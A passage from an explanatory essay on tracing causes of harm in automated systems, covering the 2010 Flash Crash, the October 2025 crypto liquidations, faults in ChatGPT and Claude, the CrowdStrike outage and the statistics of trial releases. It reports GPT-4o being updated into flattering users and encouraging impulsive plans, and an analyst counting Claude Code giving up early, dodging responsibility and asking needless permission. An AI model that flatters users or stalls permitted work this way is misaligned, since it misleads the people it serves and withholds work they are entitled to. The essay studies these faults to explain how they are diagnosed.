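Aldrich and colleagues are less sure. In their data, the market kept falling for about 15 seconds after the pause ended. It turned upward around the time that a separate stream of price reports, for trades made off the exchanges, also stopped briefly. Those reports had been late since 2:42:45, with the delay growing to 90 seconds, and for most of that time they were not marked as late. Traders could therefore see two very different prices for SPY at once. Reported prices differed by more than 50 cents in 878 quarter-second intervals that day, while no other day in the sample had more than one such interval.

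Software that treated the old prices as live might have withdrawn from the market until the confusion cleared. Or the late reports might have been only another symptom of heavy trading. Aldrich and colleagues call their findings preliminary and favour neither explanation. They also suggest that the pause could have given the late reports time to catch up. In that case, the pause would be a but-for cause of the recovery, though not enough to produce it alone.

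The pause may also have done harm, because orders for SPY stopped responding to E-mini price changes in the usual way from the moment it ended until about 2:55. It did not prevent the second crisis, since more than three minutes later Accenture's shares traded at one cent. The turn came so soon after the pause that the pause probably helped. The 15-second delay is not a strong objection, because people and firms could have used the break to decide to return. But the pause applied to every E-mini trader at once, so there is no control group to show how much further the price would have fallen without it. Regulators later extended automatic halts to individual shares.

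### Why the records have not settled it

Each group of researchers had part of the evidence. Kirilenko and colleagues knew which account made each trade, but their timestamps were accurate only to the second, and their data left out orders that never executed, including the kind Sarao was accused of placing. Aldrich and colleagues had order book changes timed to the millisecond, but not the traders' identities. Menkveld and Yueshen had one seller's trades. No group had the rules that the other traders' software followed. The audit trail that US regulators built afterwards supplies some of this missing information.

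Complete records would probably settle the factual disputes, such as whether one trader dumped 3,000 contracts, but not the but-for question of whether the crash would have happened without a particular order. A bank can rerun one loan application through its old software to see if the decision changes, because the other applicants don't react to the result. In a market, removing one order changes what everyone else does next. An investigator would therefore need every program that was running that afternoon and some way to predict how the human traders would have reacted.

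### The crypto liquidations of October 2025

A crash in cryptocurrency markets on 10 and 11 October 2025 led to a comparable dispute. Its trigger is less controversial. Prices fell sharply after President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods. The background condition was that many crypto traders had borrowed to hold positions much larger than their deposits. When such a trader's losses nearly use up the deposit, the exchange's software automatically closes the position, which is called a *liquidation*. Closing a bet on rising prices means selling, which lowers the price and can force further liquidations, so the software acts as an amplifier. The data firm CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion of liquidated positions in about a day.

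The argument was about Binance, the largest crypto exchange. A token called USDe, designed to stay close to one dollar, fell to about 65 cents on Binance while staying much nearer a dollar elsewhere. Some traders had used it as security for their borrowing, so the low price could make a sound account look insolvent. Critics blamed the drop in USDe for the crash. Binance replied that the wider market had hit its low at about 21:20 UTC, and that USDe fell severely only after 21:36. It still paid affected customers about $283 million.

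If Binance's times are right, the mispricing came after the market's low and cannot have caused it. But without the mispricing, some later liquidations might not have happened, and some customers might have avoided liquidation altogether that evening. Both sides could be partly right. Binance had an obvious interest in the outcome, so its times are more credible where other exchanges' trade records agree with them.

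As of October 2026, no one has publicly shown that machine learning caused either event or any other crash of this kind. Waddell & Reed's program followed a fixed rule, and so does software that liquidates a position when a deposit runs low. But the absence of proof is weak evidence that learning systems played no part. Kirilenko and colleagues could classify traders only by what they bought and sold, and a learned strategy can leave the same pattern of trades as one programmed by hand. To establish that a model caused a crash, investigators would need the model and the data it received, and they would also have to estimate how other traders would have responded if it had acted differently.

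## Why do faults in assistants used by millions take days or weeks to trace?

Investigators of the Flash Crash never had the programs that most traders were running. A company that runs an AI assistant has its own software, can usually go back to an earlier version, and hears constantly from users. Yet OpenAI took two days to recognise a fault it had released across ChatGPT in April 2025, and Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, took a month to start fixing a fault it introduced that August. Most of the evidence comes from the two companies' own accounts, and outsiders have been able to check only parts of it.

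### A flattering update to ChatGPT

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model that ran ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI trains a model partly by scoring its answers and adjusting it to produce more answers that score well. One change in the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scoring. Others involved the model's memory of past conversations and fresher data. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each change had looked beneficial on its own. The company's early assessment was that together they weakened the influence of the main score, which had limited sycophancy.

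OpenAI also tested the combined version. The results of its *evaluations*, fixed sets of test tasks with scored answers, generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Neither test measured sycophancy, and the users' approval was misleading because people tend to like a model that agrees with them. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though none named sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision. It did not say how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well, so it is hard to know how many good updates OpenAI would have held back if it had always heeded them.

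By Sunday 27 April, early use and feedback had made the fault clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the *system prompt*, the instructions a model receives before the user's first message, which quickly removed much of the harm. On Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours. OpenAI could do this without knowing which change was responsible, because all the changes had been released in one update and the previous version still worked. On 2 May its explanation was still tentative, and it reported no experiment that tested the changes separately.

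### Three faults at once in Claude

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three separate faults in the systems that run Claude. The company introduced the faults on 5, 25 and 26 August 2025, so it had no single package to withdraw.

The first fault sent about 0.8% of requests for a model called Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. If, for example, 5% of answers disappointed users in an ordinary week and misrouting doubled that chance, the overall rate would rise only to 5.04%. A school holiday could easily change the rate by more than that.

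The fault was far worse for some users than this average suggests. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, the same person's follow-up questions were likely to go there too. One user could get a run of poor answers while a colleague saw nothing wrong, so their reports could conflict even though both were accurate.

On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers sent many more of them to the wrong place. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Complaints rose sharply on the 29th, but staff did not immediately connect them with such a routine change. The other two faults were also active by then, and one of them occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Because the faults affected different models at different rates, no single cause could explain all the complaints, and an engineer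 looking for one would have rejected each of the real causes in turn.

The third fault had a longer history. Claude writes by calculating a probability for each possible next *token*, a word or piece of a word, and choosing among the likelier ones. In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers noticed that the software sometimes dropped the likeliest token, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they traced the problem to calculations done at two different levels of precision. They corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed. Removing it exposed a second fault, in a shortcut for finding the likeliest tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results.

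To confirm a cause, an engineer usually tries to *reproduce* the fault, or make it happen on purpose. She can then remove the suspected cause and see whether the fault disappears, as the but-for test requires. This fault appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed it in one model, Haiku 3.5, and found user reports consistent with it in another, Opus 3. It never reproduced the fault in Sonnet 4 but withdrew the change there too. That was sensible when the change was easy to undo, but it did not establish whether the fault had harmed Sonnet 4's users.

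Anthropic also restricts its engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. This protects users' privacy, but it kept engineers from reading many of the answers they needed to see. The company's evaluations did not help much either, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic had similar trouble the next spring with Claude Code, a tool in which Claude writes and edits software. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which Anthropic published on 23 April 2026, attributes the trouble to three changes to the product, not to the underlying models.

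On 4 March the company deliberately lowered the default "effort" setting, which controls how long Claude reasons, from high to medium, and told users about the change. In its tests, medium effort had slightly lowered intelligence and made waits much shorter. The company later decided that this was the wrong tradeoff.

The second change, on 26 March, was meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once from any session idle for more than an hour. A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn. Claude kept working but lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it repeated itself and picked odd tools. Anthropic believes the bug also used up people's usage allowances faster, because the system had to reprocess text it would normally have stored. The complaints about these two problems appeared unrelated.

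Anthropic's staff struggled to reproduce this bug because of two unrelated experiments. One, which ran only inside the company, changed how messages were queued. The other changed how the product displayed Claude's reasoning and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. The bug had also passed human and automated code reviews. Anthropic later gave two of its models the faulty code and the related code needed to understand it. Opus 4.7 found the bug, but the older Opus 4.6 did not.

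On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between actions and usually 100 in a final answer. The instruction made Claude write worse code, and Anthropic removed it four days later.

The first two faults overlapped for 12 days, from 26 March to 7 April. Anthropic restored the higher effort setting on 7 April, but the deletion bug ran for three more days. Anyone who judged the reversal by whether complaints stopped could have concluded that the lower setting had been harmless.

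By Anthropic's dates, none of the three faults was active between 10 and 16 April. But on 14 April, Fortune (2026) reported that many developers had seen a significant recent decline. They may have been describing earlier weeks, or still using a version without the correction. Anthropic may also have missed a fault.

| Change | Share affected | First sign | Cause found | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
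| GPT-4o update, 24–25 April 2025 | Users of GPT-4o in ChatGPT | Testers' unease before release | Tentative explanation by 2 May | Rollback, 28–29 April |
| Claude: wrong servers, 5 August 2025 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, 16% in the worst hour | Complaints in early August | By 4 September | 4–18 September |
| Claude: stray characters, 25 August 2025 | No figure published | Foreign characters in answers | By 2 September | 2 September |
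| Claude: dropped tokens, 26 August 2025 | No figure published | Trouble with Haiku 3.5 | By 17 September | From 4 September |
| Claude Code: lower effort, 4 March 2026 | Users who kept the default | Complaints soon after release | Deliberate change | 7 April |
| Claude Code: deleted reasoning, 26 March 2026 | Sessions idle for over an hour | Forgetful, repetitive work | After more than a week | 10 April |
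| Claude Code: word limits, 16 April 2026 | Users of three models | A lower score on one evaluation | By 20 April | 20 April |

A fault can last for weeks even when it is not difficult to diagnose. The effort setting stayed in place for 34 days although Anthropic knew what it had changed. The company first tried to make the setting easier to see so that people could raise it themselves, but most kept the default. Anthropic therefore spent much of the delay deciding what to do. The fault that sent requests to the wrong servers lasted 30 days before the first correction, and most of that time was spent noticing and diagnosing it.

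### Removing one change at a time

*Ablation* means removing one element of a system at a time and measuring what changes. Anthropic used it to find the fault in the system prompt. Its staff had tested the new instruction for weeks before release and seen no decline. During the investigation, they deleted lines from the prompt one by one and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A small drop on one of several evaluations could be chance, though this is less likely when two models show it. Ablation can reveal only what the evaluations measure, so it would probably have found nothing with the original set.

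The result also depends on how causes combine. Suppose a company has made two changes, A and B.

| Version tested | If the harm needs both changes | If either change is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Neither change | No harm | No harm |
| A only | No harm | Harm |
| B only | No harm | Harm |
| Both changes | Harm | Harm |

Removing one change at a time exposes a harm that needs two changes together, but it misses a harm that either change could cause alone, as with the bank's two faulty updates. Adding changes one at a time to the old version exposes the second kind of harm but misses the first. OpenAI tested its adjustments to GPT-4o separately before combining them, so those tests could not have revealed a harm that needed several of them. Anthropic says that its word limits did damage in combination with other changes to the prompt, and removing a line can expose that kind of harm.

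An engineer can add each change alone to the old version and remove each alone from the new version. With two changes, these tests cover every combination, but with four they don't. Suppose the changes are A, B, C and D, and the harm occurs whenever A or B is present together with C or D. Adding any one change to the old version does no harm, and removing any one from the new version leaves the harm in place, so none of the eight tests identifies a cause. The engineer would have to test pairs of changes.

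A company with many users can narrow the search for a fault's cause by comparing groups of users. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced a mostly harmless fault this way. In November 2025, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175% after the launch of a new model, GPT-5.1. Some months later, it found that an optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Nerdy responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses. People who choose that personality might ask more about fantasy, so OpenAI also compared answers to the same tasks during training. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the scoring meant to encourage the Nerdy style favoured answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins.

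The habit had also spread to answers without the Nerdy personality, so withdrawing that personality in March 2026 did not end it. OpenAI had begun training its next model, GPT-5.5, before it found the cause, and that model had the habit too. Slow diagnosis allowed the fault to pass into a new model, whereas in the bank example it did no further harm once the manager had restored the old software.

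### What outsiders could check

Stella Laurenzo, a director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, analysed records of Claude Code sessions before Anthropic published its explanation. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, she examined 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls, which are actions such as opening or editing a file. She found that Claude had shifted from reading files first towards editing them first. TechRadar adds that she counted how often Claude gave up early, dodged responsibility or asked for needless permission, and that the total rose from zero in early March to about ten a day. These symptoms fit Anthropic's explanation, though she could not have tailored her findings to it.

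Her data came from one company's work, with no control group. She also dated the decline to around February, before the first change on Anthropic's list. Part of this difference in dates may come from another change that month, when Anthropic began hiding Claude's reasoning from the screen. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied to her that this affected only the display. If so, some reasoning that appeared to be missing may only have been hidden, though that would not explain the change in how Claude edited files.

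Other outside figures are weaker evidence. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that the security firm TrustedSec measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. The firm tracked defects, security problems and completed tasks, but without its method nobody can tell how much of the drop came from Anthropic's changes. Anthropic's 3% figure concerns one instruction and one evaluation, so it is not an estimate of the same drop. Nolan also cites tests by the security company Veracode, in which the newest Claude model introduced vulnerabilities in 52% of tasks. Two earlier Claude models did so in 51% and 50% of tasks, so the tests provide little evidence of a decline.

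Complaints alone are even weaker evidence of a fault. Centrum.cz's *Google má problém* describes a reader poll of more than 1,200 people in which over 60% said that Google's assistant Gemini had got worse in recent months. The respondents chose to take part, and nobody has identified a fault that would explain their answers.

Many users suspected that Anthropic was rationing computing power. Anthropic says it never intentionally degrades its models, and it told Nolan that the faults had specific technical causes. But it also acknowledged that demand had strained its infrastructure, and it knowingly gave up some quality for speed and lower usage when it chose a lower effort setting. The published dates and corrections don't show why it made that choice. Nolan also reports that Anthropic's early statements implied users were largely to blame, which is a reason to want evidence from outside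 the company.

One independent group now runs Claude Code every day on a fixed set of programming tasks. FeedBagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* says Anthropic's 2025 account prompted the project. Such a tracker could catch a broad decline without the company's help, but it would probably have missed the deletion bug because automated tests are unlikely to leave a session idle for an hour.

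*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how OpenAI investigated complaints that Codex, its coding assistant, had got worse. The company moved its staff onto the same setup as customers, removed more than 60 feature flags (switches that turn parts of the software on or off), and began linking users' reports to the exact hardware that had produced each answer. The team found no single large cause, but it found several small problems, including a bug that made answers switch language in fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

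It missed at least one other fault. Fitch's *Ghost in the Codex Machine* traces that fault to a security measure that OpenAI released on 1 October 2025. The measure removed settings that some users' programs needed to find fast mathematical software. The programs still ran, but one of Fitch's tests took 11 times as long. Monitoring tools could not detect the removal because it happened before they started. Fitch, an engineer outside OpenAI, reported the cause on 8 January 2026, and the company accepted a correction the next day, 100 days after the faulty release.

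Fitch describes the episode partly to advertise his skills, but the note accompanying OpenAI's fix confirms that removing the settings could cause significant slowdowns. The fault affected only certain setups, so it does not explain the wider complaints about Codex. Fitch could trace it because OpenAI publishes the code for that part of Codex, whereas outsiders had no such access to the servers behind Anthropic's faults of August 2025.

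## How much can a trial release reveal before everyone gets a change?

OpenAI and Anthropic learned of many of their faults from complaints, after users had the change. A company can often find out sooner by giving a change to some users and comparing them with others who don't have it yet. The comparison can last a few days or years, depending on the method.

In a *randomised test*, or A/B test, software randomly assigns users to the old version or the new one. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, gathered the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. They report that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, and that a typical experiment lasts between three days and three months.

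A *staged release* gives a change to a small share of users first and widens it step by step. The users still waiting serve as the control group, provided the company picks the early users at random. If it starts with volunteers or one country, the comparison is confounded, as it is when a bank tries an update first in its busiest branches. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) describes a system in which an algorithm monitors the early users continuously and determines whether to withdraw the change, widen it or wait. This monitoring requires a *sequential test*, which sets a stricter threshold to allow for repeated checks. With an ordinary test, checking ten times as results come in and stopping at the first significant result raises the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 19%.

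A staged release loses its control group when the last users receive the change. A *long-term holdout* avoids this by withholding the change from a few users for months or years after everyone else has it.

Companies also test changes internally, but *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) points out that a test environment differs from the live one in many ways, so some faulty changes will pass even sophisticated tests.

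### The CrowdStrike update of 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, security software that detects attacks on organisations' computers. Its sensor, the part installed on each computer, receives two kinds of update. CrowdStrike released new sensor code in stages, starting with its own staff. The other kind, "content" files, tells the sensor which suspicious behaviour to look for. CrowdStrike sent out 10 to 12 of these a day without staging them, and Adam Meyers, a company executive, told Congress that they had gone "to all customers in one session" (IT Brew's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress for July outage* (2024)).

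At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a content file that crashed Windows. It withdrew the file 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the file had hit about 8.5 million devices by then. That was under 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them ran critical services. Airlines grounded flights and hospitals cancelled surgeries. At the House Committee on Homeland Security hearing published as *An Outage Strikes* (2025), one member cited an insurer's estimate of $5.4 billion in losses.

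The new file required the sensor to check a 21st input, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. The sensor tried to read the missing value, and Windows crashed. This mismatch had existed since February. CrowdStrike had run a stress test and released four earlier files of the same type without trouble, because all of them used a wildcard for the 21st input. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor didn't need to read that input. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the program that checked new files was also written to expect 21 inputs from the sensor.

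Withdrawing the file after 78 minutes protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair the others. Many of those kept restarting and crashing before they could download a corrected file. The instructions in Microsoft's *KB5042421* were to start the machine in safe mode, find the file and delete it by hand, which on some machines also required a recovery key for the encrypted disk. Some computers recovered after several ordinary restarts. CrowdStrike introduced an automated repair on 22 July, and about 99% of its Windows sensors were online by 29 July, ten days after the faulty release. In cases like this one, the exposure formula therefore needs a fifth stage for repair, because each machine's outage lasted until it was fixed.

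A staged release would have helped a great deal. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to one in a hundred of the machines that crashed, the file would have disabled about 85,000 computers. CrowdStrike would also have noticed the problem quickly, since it takes no statistical analysis to see that nearly every computer in a trial has gone offline.

Eric Swalwell, a member of the House subcommittee, said the security firm Symantec had begun releasing updates incrementally after a similar failure in 2007.

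CrowdStrike now releases content files in what TechTarget's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress, shares updates* calls "concentric rings", first to its own systems, then to customers who volunteer for early access, then to everybody else. The company waits and collects data at each ring before moving to the next. According to CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025), customers can also schedule updates or lock their machines to one version, and a sensor that detects repeated crashes automatically puts the machine into safe mode. The automatic safe mode matters most for repair, because it does not depend on catching the fault before release.

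Staging a release delays updates for most customers, and heise online's *One year after the Crowdstrike disaster* notes that a security sensor with delayed updates is slower to recognise the newest attacks. But the delay can be short. Releasing the file to a first group an hour before everyone else would have been enough to reveal this fault, and most customers would have received a working file only an hour late.

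### Comparing before with after

When everyone gets a change at once, a company can still compare one week with the last, as CrowdStrike did to measure its recovery. The number of sensors online normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so a large drop was obvious. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% were back by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July. By then the gap was no larger than the normal variation, so CrowdStrike could not tell from the comparison whether any crashed machines still needed repair.

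Having more users would not make small increases in harm easier to detect, because whatever causes the weekly variation affects many people together and so does not average out in a larger group. If a harm normally affects between 0.9 and 1.1 people per 10,000 each week, a jump to 2.0 stands out, but a rise from 1.0 to 1.1 looks like normal variation, whether the company has a million users or a billion.

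After everyone has received a change, a company can still get a better comparison by withdrawing it from a random half of its users. Those users become a control group, although they have already had the change. If the harm persists after the withdrawal, as it did on the crashed computers, the two groups may look equally bad and the change may appear harmless.

Another approach is to compare people who happened to get more of something with people who got less. Sigerson and colleagues describe a check on this approach at Pandora, a music streaming service that ran a 21-month experiment on how many advertisements listeners heard. Researchers could compare the experiment's results with estimates made without random assignment. Even with elaborate statistical corrections, those estimates were often biased, and some had the wrong sign, which might have led a company to conclude that a harmful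 change was beneficial.

### How many users a test needs

Suppose a company tries a new version of its assistant on 10,000 people and none of them suffers a certain harm. The true risk could still be above zero. If each person's risk is p, the chance that all n people escape harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is roughly the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this rule to surgeons who have done a procedure more than 30 times without a disaster. For the assistant, the upper limit is about 3 per 10,000, which would be 300,000 people among a billion users.

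The rule assumes that the people in the trial resemble everyone else. Sigerson and colleagues warn that short experiments contain too many highly active users and can leave out people who did not visit during the test.

Most harms also occur without the change, so the company has to compare two rates. It must choose how often it will accept a false alarm, usually 5% of the time when there is no real difference (the *significance level*), and how often it wants to detect a real one, usually 80% of the time (the *power*). For a rare harm, the number of users needed in each group is then roughly:

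**n ≈ 7.85 × (old rate + new rate) ÷ (new rate − old rate)²**

The table applies this to a harm that affects 1.0 in 10,000 users each week under the old version. The third column shows how many extra people are harmed among those who have the new version during the test.

| New weekly rate per 10,000 | Users needed in each group | Extra people harmed in a one-week test | Extra people harmed each week among a billion users |
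|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 235,000 | about 24 | 100,000 |
| 1.5 | 785,000 | about 39 | 50,000 |
| 1.1 | 16.5 million | about 165 | 10,000 |

The sample-size formula squares the difference between the rates, so detecting a rise one-tenth as large takes about 70 times as many users. Detecting a rise to 1.01 would take 1.6 billion people in each group for a week, though that rise would harm another 1,000 people a week among a billion users. The company could instead run the test for longer, if the harm affects different people independently from week to week.

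Scale usually makes oversight harder, but it helps a large company detect small increases in harm during a trial release. Even with half its users in each group, a service with a million users could reliably detect a rise in one week only if the rate of harm went from 1 to about 1.6 per 10,000 people. A company with a billion users could release the change to a random 1%, or 10 million people, and compare them with the other 990 million. A control group that large adds almost no chance variation, so the company would need only about 9 million people with the new version to detect a rise to 1.1. In that week the trial would harm about 100 extra people, compared with 10,000 if everyone had received the change.

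The advantage is smaller when the company tests many things. At the 5% significance level, a harmless change will look harmful on a given measure about 2.5% of the time. A platform that ran 10,000 tests of harmless changes in a year would get about 250 false alarms on each measure it watched. It can demand stronger evidence before reacting, but then it needs more users or more time to catch real harms.

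### Users who affect one another

These calculations assume that giving one person the new version does not change what happens to anyone else. Suppose 1,000 people are competing for 100 jobs, and a random half get an assistant that writes better applications. They win 60 of the jobs and the others win 40. The assistant appears to raise a person's chance of getting a job by half, from 8% to 12%. But if everyone gets it, there are still only 100 jobs, so the average chance is 10%, the same as if nobody had it. A test with a million applicants and 100,000 jobs would give the same misleading result with a much smaller margin of error.

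Statisticians call this *interference*, and it can also hide harm. If users of the new version pass false rumours to their friends in the control group, both groups end up believing them, and the difference between the groups shrinks.

One remedy is to assign whole clusters of connected people to the same version. *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (2026) describes such a method at Kuaishou, a video platform with hundreds of millions of users. The method is designed to form clusters of similar size with as few connections as possible between them. Assigning people by cluster reduces statistical power, because people in a cluster tend to resemble one another and so each adds less independent information. In clusters of 100 people, even a correlation of 0.01 between members' outcomes would double the number of users needed per group in the example above, from 16.5 million to about 33 million.

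LinkedIn has a harder version of the problem, since a change to what job seekers see also affects employers. Su (2026), in *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces*, reports a clustering method that cut this spillover threefold compared with earlier versions and doubled the test's statistical power. Some bias remained, and Su concludes that clustering alone cannot remove it. Some systems have no separate clusters. Each of the trading firms in 2010 could have tested its own safety thresholds for years without learning what would happen when many firms withdrew from the market at once.

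### Harms that appear after the test

Short tests are usually a fair guide to longer ones, at least for how much people use a service. Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 Netflix tests in which the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. The experts at their workshop mostly agreed that an effect rarely changes from positive to negative.

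But the exceptions include the kind of change a safety team would care about. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of its usual quality rules, such as those against clickbait. After a month, these users were more active on most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than other users. A two-week test would have made dropping the rules look beneficial, and so would a two-month test if the reversal came after the test ended.

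An effect can also grow over time without changing direction. In Pandora's advertising experiment, some effects were more than twice as large after a year as after two months. All these results concern activity or revenue, which platforms record for everyone. There is less evidence about how harms to users develop. A habit of relying on an assistant for every decision might take longer to form than a habit of skipping clickbait.

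A company can measure long-term effects directly with a holdout, a group of users who stay on the old version. At a company with a billion users, a 1% holdout would be large enough to detect the rise from 1.0 to 1.1. Few companies run many long-term holdouts. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) used a test of about 1.3 million people at WeChat Search, part of the Chinese messaging app. It was one of only two long experiments on a single change that WeChat Search ran during the study period, because such experiments are expensive. The company has to maintain the old version and deny some users an improvement. It will also keep altering the new version, so after a year the holdout measures the combined effect of many changes.

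*SQR* (2018), which sets out rules for widening online experiments, warns that most holdouts run for a long time and end "without any learning". It recommends them only when a company has a clear question, such as whether people will use a feature differently over time. That is sensible for ordinary features, but a company following this advice would not keep a holdout to catch harms that nobody has thought of yet, and it cannot go back and create one once it learns what to look for.

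### Outcomes nobody measures

Even a large, long test with separate clusters can't show how a change affects an outcome that nobody records. OpenAI, for example, checked whether people liked its GPT-4o update but did not measure sycophancy. Companies mostly measure what they already log, such as clicks, visits and time spent.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, measured how warmly people felt towards supporters of the opposing political party, which a platform would not normally record. In the summer of 2024, they recruited 1,256 American users of X, formerly Twitter, who installed a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds. A language model identified posts expressing hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes. The preprint's figures may differ from those in the version *Science* published in 2025.

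For the first three days, the extension changed nothing. For the next seven, it pushed these posts far down the feed for a random group of participants, while a control group kept the normal feed. In a parallel experiment with different people, it added more such posts. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer of the posts ended up rating the other party 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group did (95% interval 0.15 to 4.06). People who saw more of them ended up rating it 2.48 degrees colder than their own control group did (0.17 to 4.79).

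Both intervals come close to zero, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But the two experiments moved feelings in opposite directions, as predicted, so chance is a less likely explanation than it would be for either one alone. The researchers compare each shift to about three years of change in American attitudes. This may make the effect look more important than it is, because they took the final measurement the day after the experiment and do not know how long the shift lasted.

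X's ordinary measures might not have exposed the change. The researchers found no significant difference in visits, time spent, reposts or likes. They suggest that any effect on engagement would be small, but their study was too small to establish this. Participants who saw more hostile posts reposted 1.07% of what they saw, against 0.52% in the control group, but this difference was not statistically significant. If the difference was real, a company that counted reposts as a success would have recorded the more hostile feed as an improvement. Complaints might not have exposed the change either, since about three-quarters of participants, across all groups, said they had noticed no effect on their experience.

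The participants were paid, identified as Democrats or Republicans, used X in a desktop browser, and had feeds with at least 5% political content. The experiment also ran during an election summer. The effect could be smaller for people who see little politics, or in a politically quieter year. The extension only changed what about a thousand people read. If X altered every feed, its users might also start to post differently, and no experiment on a thousand scattered users could measure that.

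## Can one person's harm be traced to a system that millions use?

A trial release compares groups of users, but a court usually has to decide what happened to one person. Suppose a country expects 10,000 cases of an illness in a year, and 11,000 occur in the first year that everyone uses a new AI assistant. If the cases arise independently, chance would typically move the total by only about 100, so it is very unlikely to explain 1,000 extra cases. If researchers could rule out every other cause, they would be almost certain that the assistant had made people ill. But if it prevented no cases, 10,000 of the 11,000 people would have fallen ill anyway, and researchers could not tell from the totals which ones.

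### From extra cases to one person's case

The *probability of causation* is the chance that a person who used a system and suffered a harm would have escaped it without the system. Epidemiologists often estimate it from the *relative risk* (RR), which is the risk with the system divided by the risk without it:

**probability of causation = 1 − 1/RR**

In the example, RR is 1.1 and the probability is about 9%, or 1,000 extra cases out of 11,000. The probability rises to 50% if a system doubles the risk and 67% if it triples the risk.

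The formula assumes no confounding. If a recession that year would have caused 600 of the extra cases without the assistant, then the assistant caused only 400, and the probability falls below 4%. The formula also assumes that the system prevents no cases. Prevented cases offset caused ones in the total, as with the bank's update, so if the assistant prevented 2,000, the probability rises to 27%. The formula also misses illnesses that the system only brings forward. If the assistant makes someone fall ill in March instead of November, the year's total stays the same, so the formula leaves her out even though she lost eight months of health.

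The computer scientists Jin Tian and Judea Pearl showed in *Probabilities of Causation* (2000) how much researchers can still conclude when these assumptions fail. If the comparison is fair but the system might prevent some cases, 1 − 1/RR becomes the lowest possible share of cases that the system caused. The highest possible share is the percentage of people who would escape the harm without the system divided by the percentage who suffer it with the system, capped at 100%. Suppose 80% of people suffer a harm with a system and 60% without it. The lowest share is 25%. The highest is 50%, because only 40% of people would have escaped without the system, so it can have caused at most 40 of every 80 cases. For a rare illness, nearly everybody would escape without the system, so the range in the first example runs from 9% to 100%.

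Confounding makes the simple formula unreliable, but researchers can sometimes learn more from an experiment and records of people's own choices together than from either alone. In a hypothetical example from Tian and Pearl, 16 of every 1,000 people assigned to take a drug in an experiment die, compared with 14 of every 1,000 assigned to go without it. The simple formula gives a 12.5% probability of causation. Outside the experiment, 2 of the 1,000 people who choose to take the drug die, compared with 28 of the 1,000 who choose not to.

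The experiment implies that 28 of these 2,000 people would have died if none had taken the drug. The 28 deaths among those who went without it account for all of these, so both of the people who took the drug and died would have lived without it. The probability of causation is therefore 100%. With so few deaths, sampling error would make any real conclusion much weaker. Still, the example shows that it is sometimes possible to determine what caused an individual's harm, and that an individual's claim can be strong even when the relative risk is close to 1.

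### ChatGPT users in crisis

In October 2025, when ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of them (about 1.2 million people) had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. It estimated that 0.07% (about 560,000) showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% (about 1.2 million) showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some people were probably in more than one group.

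These figures have no control group and don't estimate how much harm ChatGPT caused. About one US adult in 20 reports having had serious thoughts of suicide in the past year, so a service with hundreds of millions of users would have many users in crisis even if it had no effect on them. Some people may turn to ChatGPT because they are already in crisis, and some may feel better afterwards.

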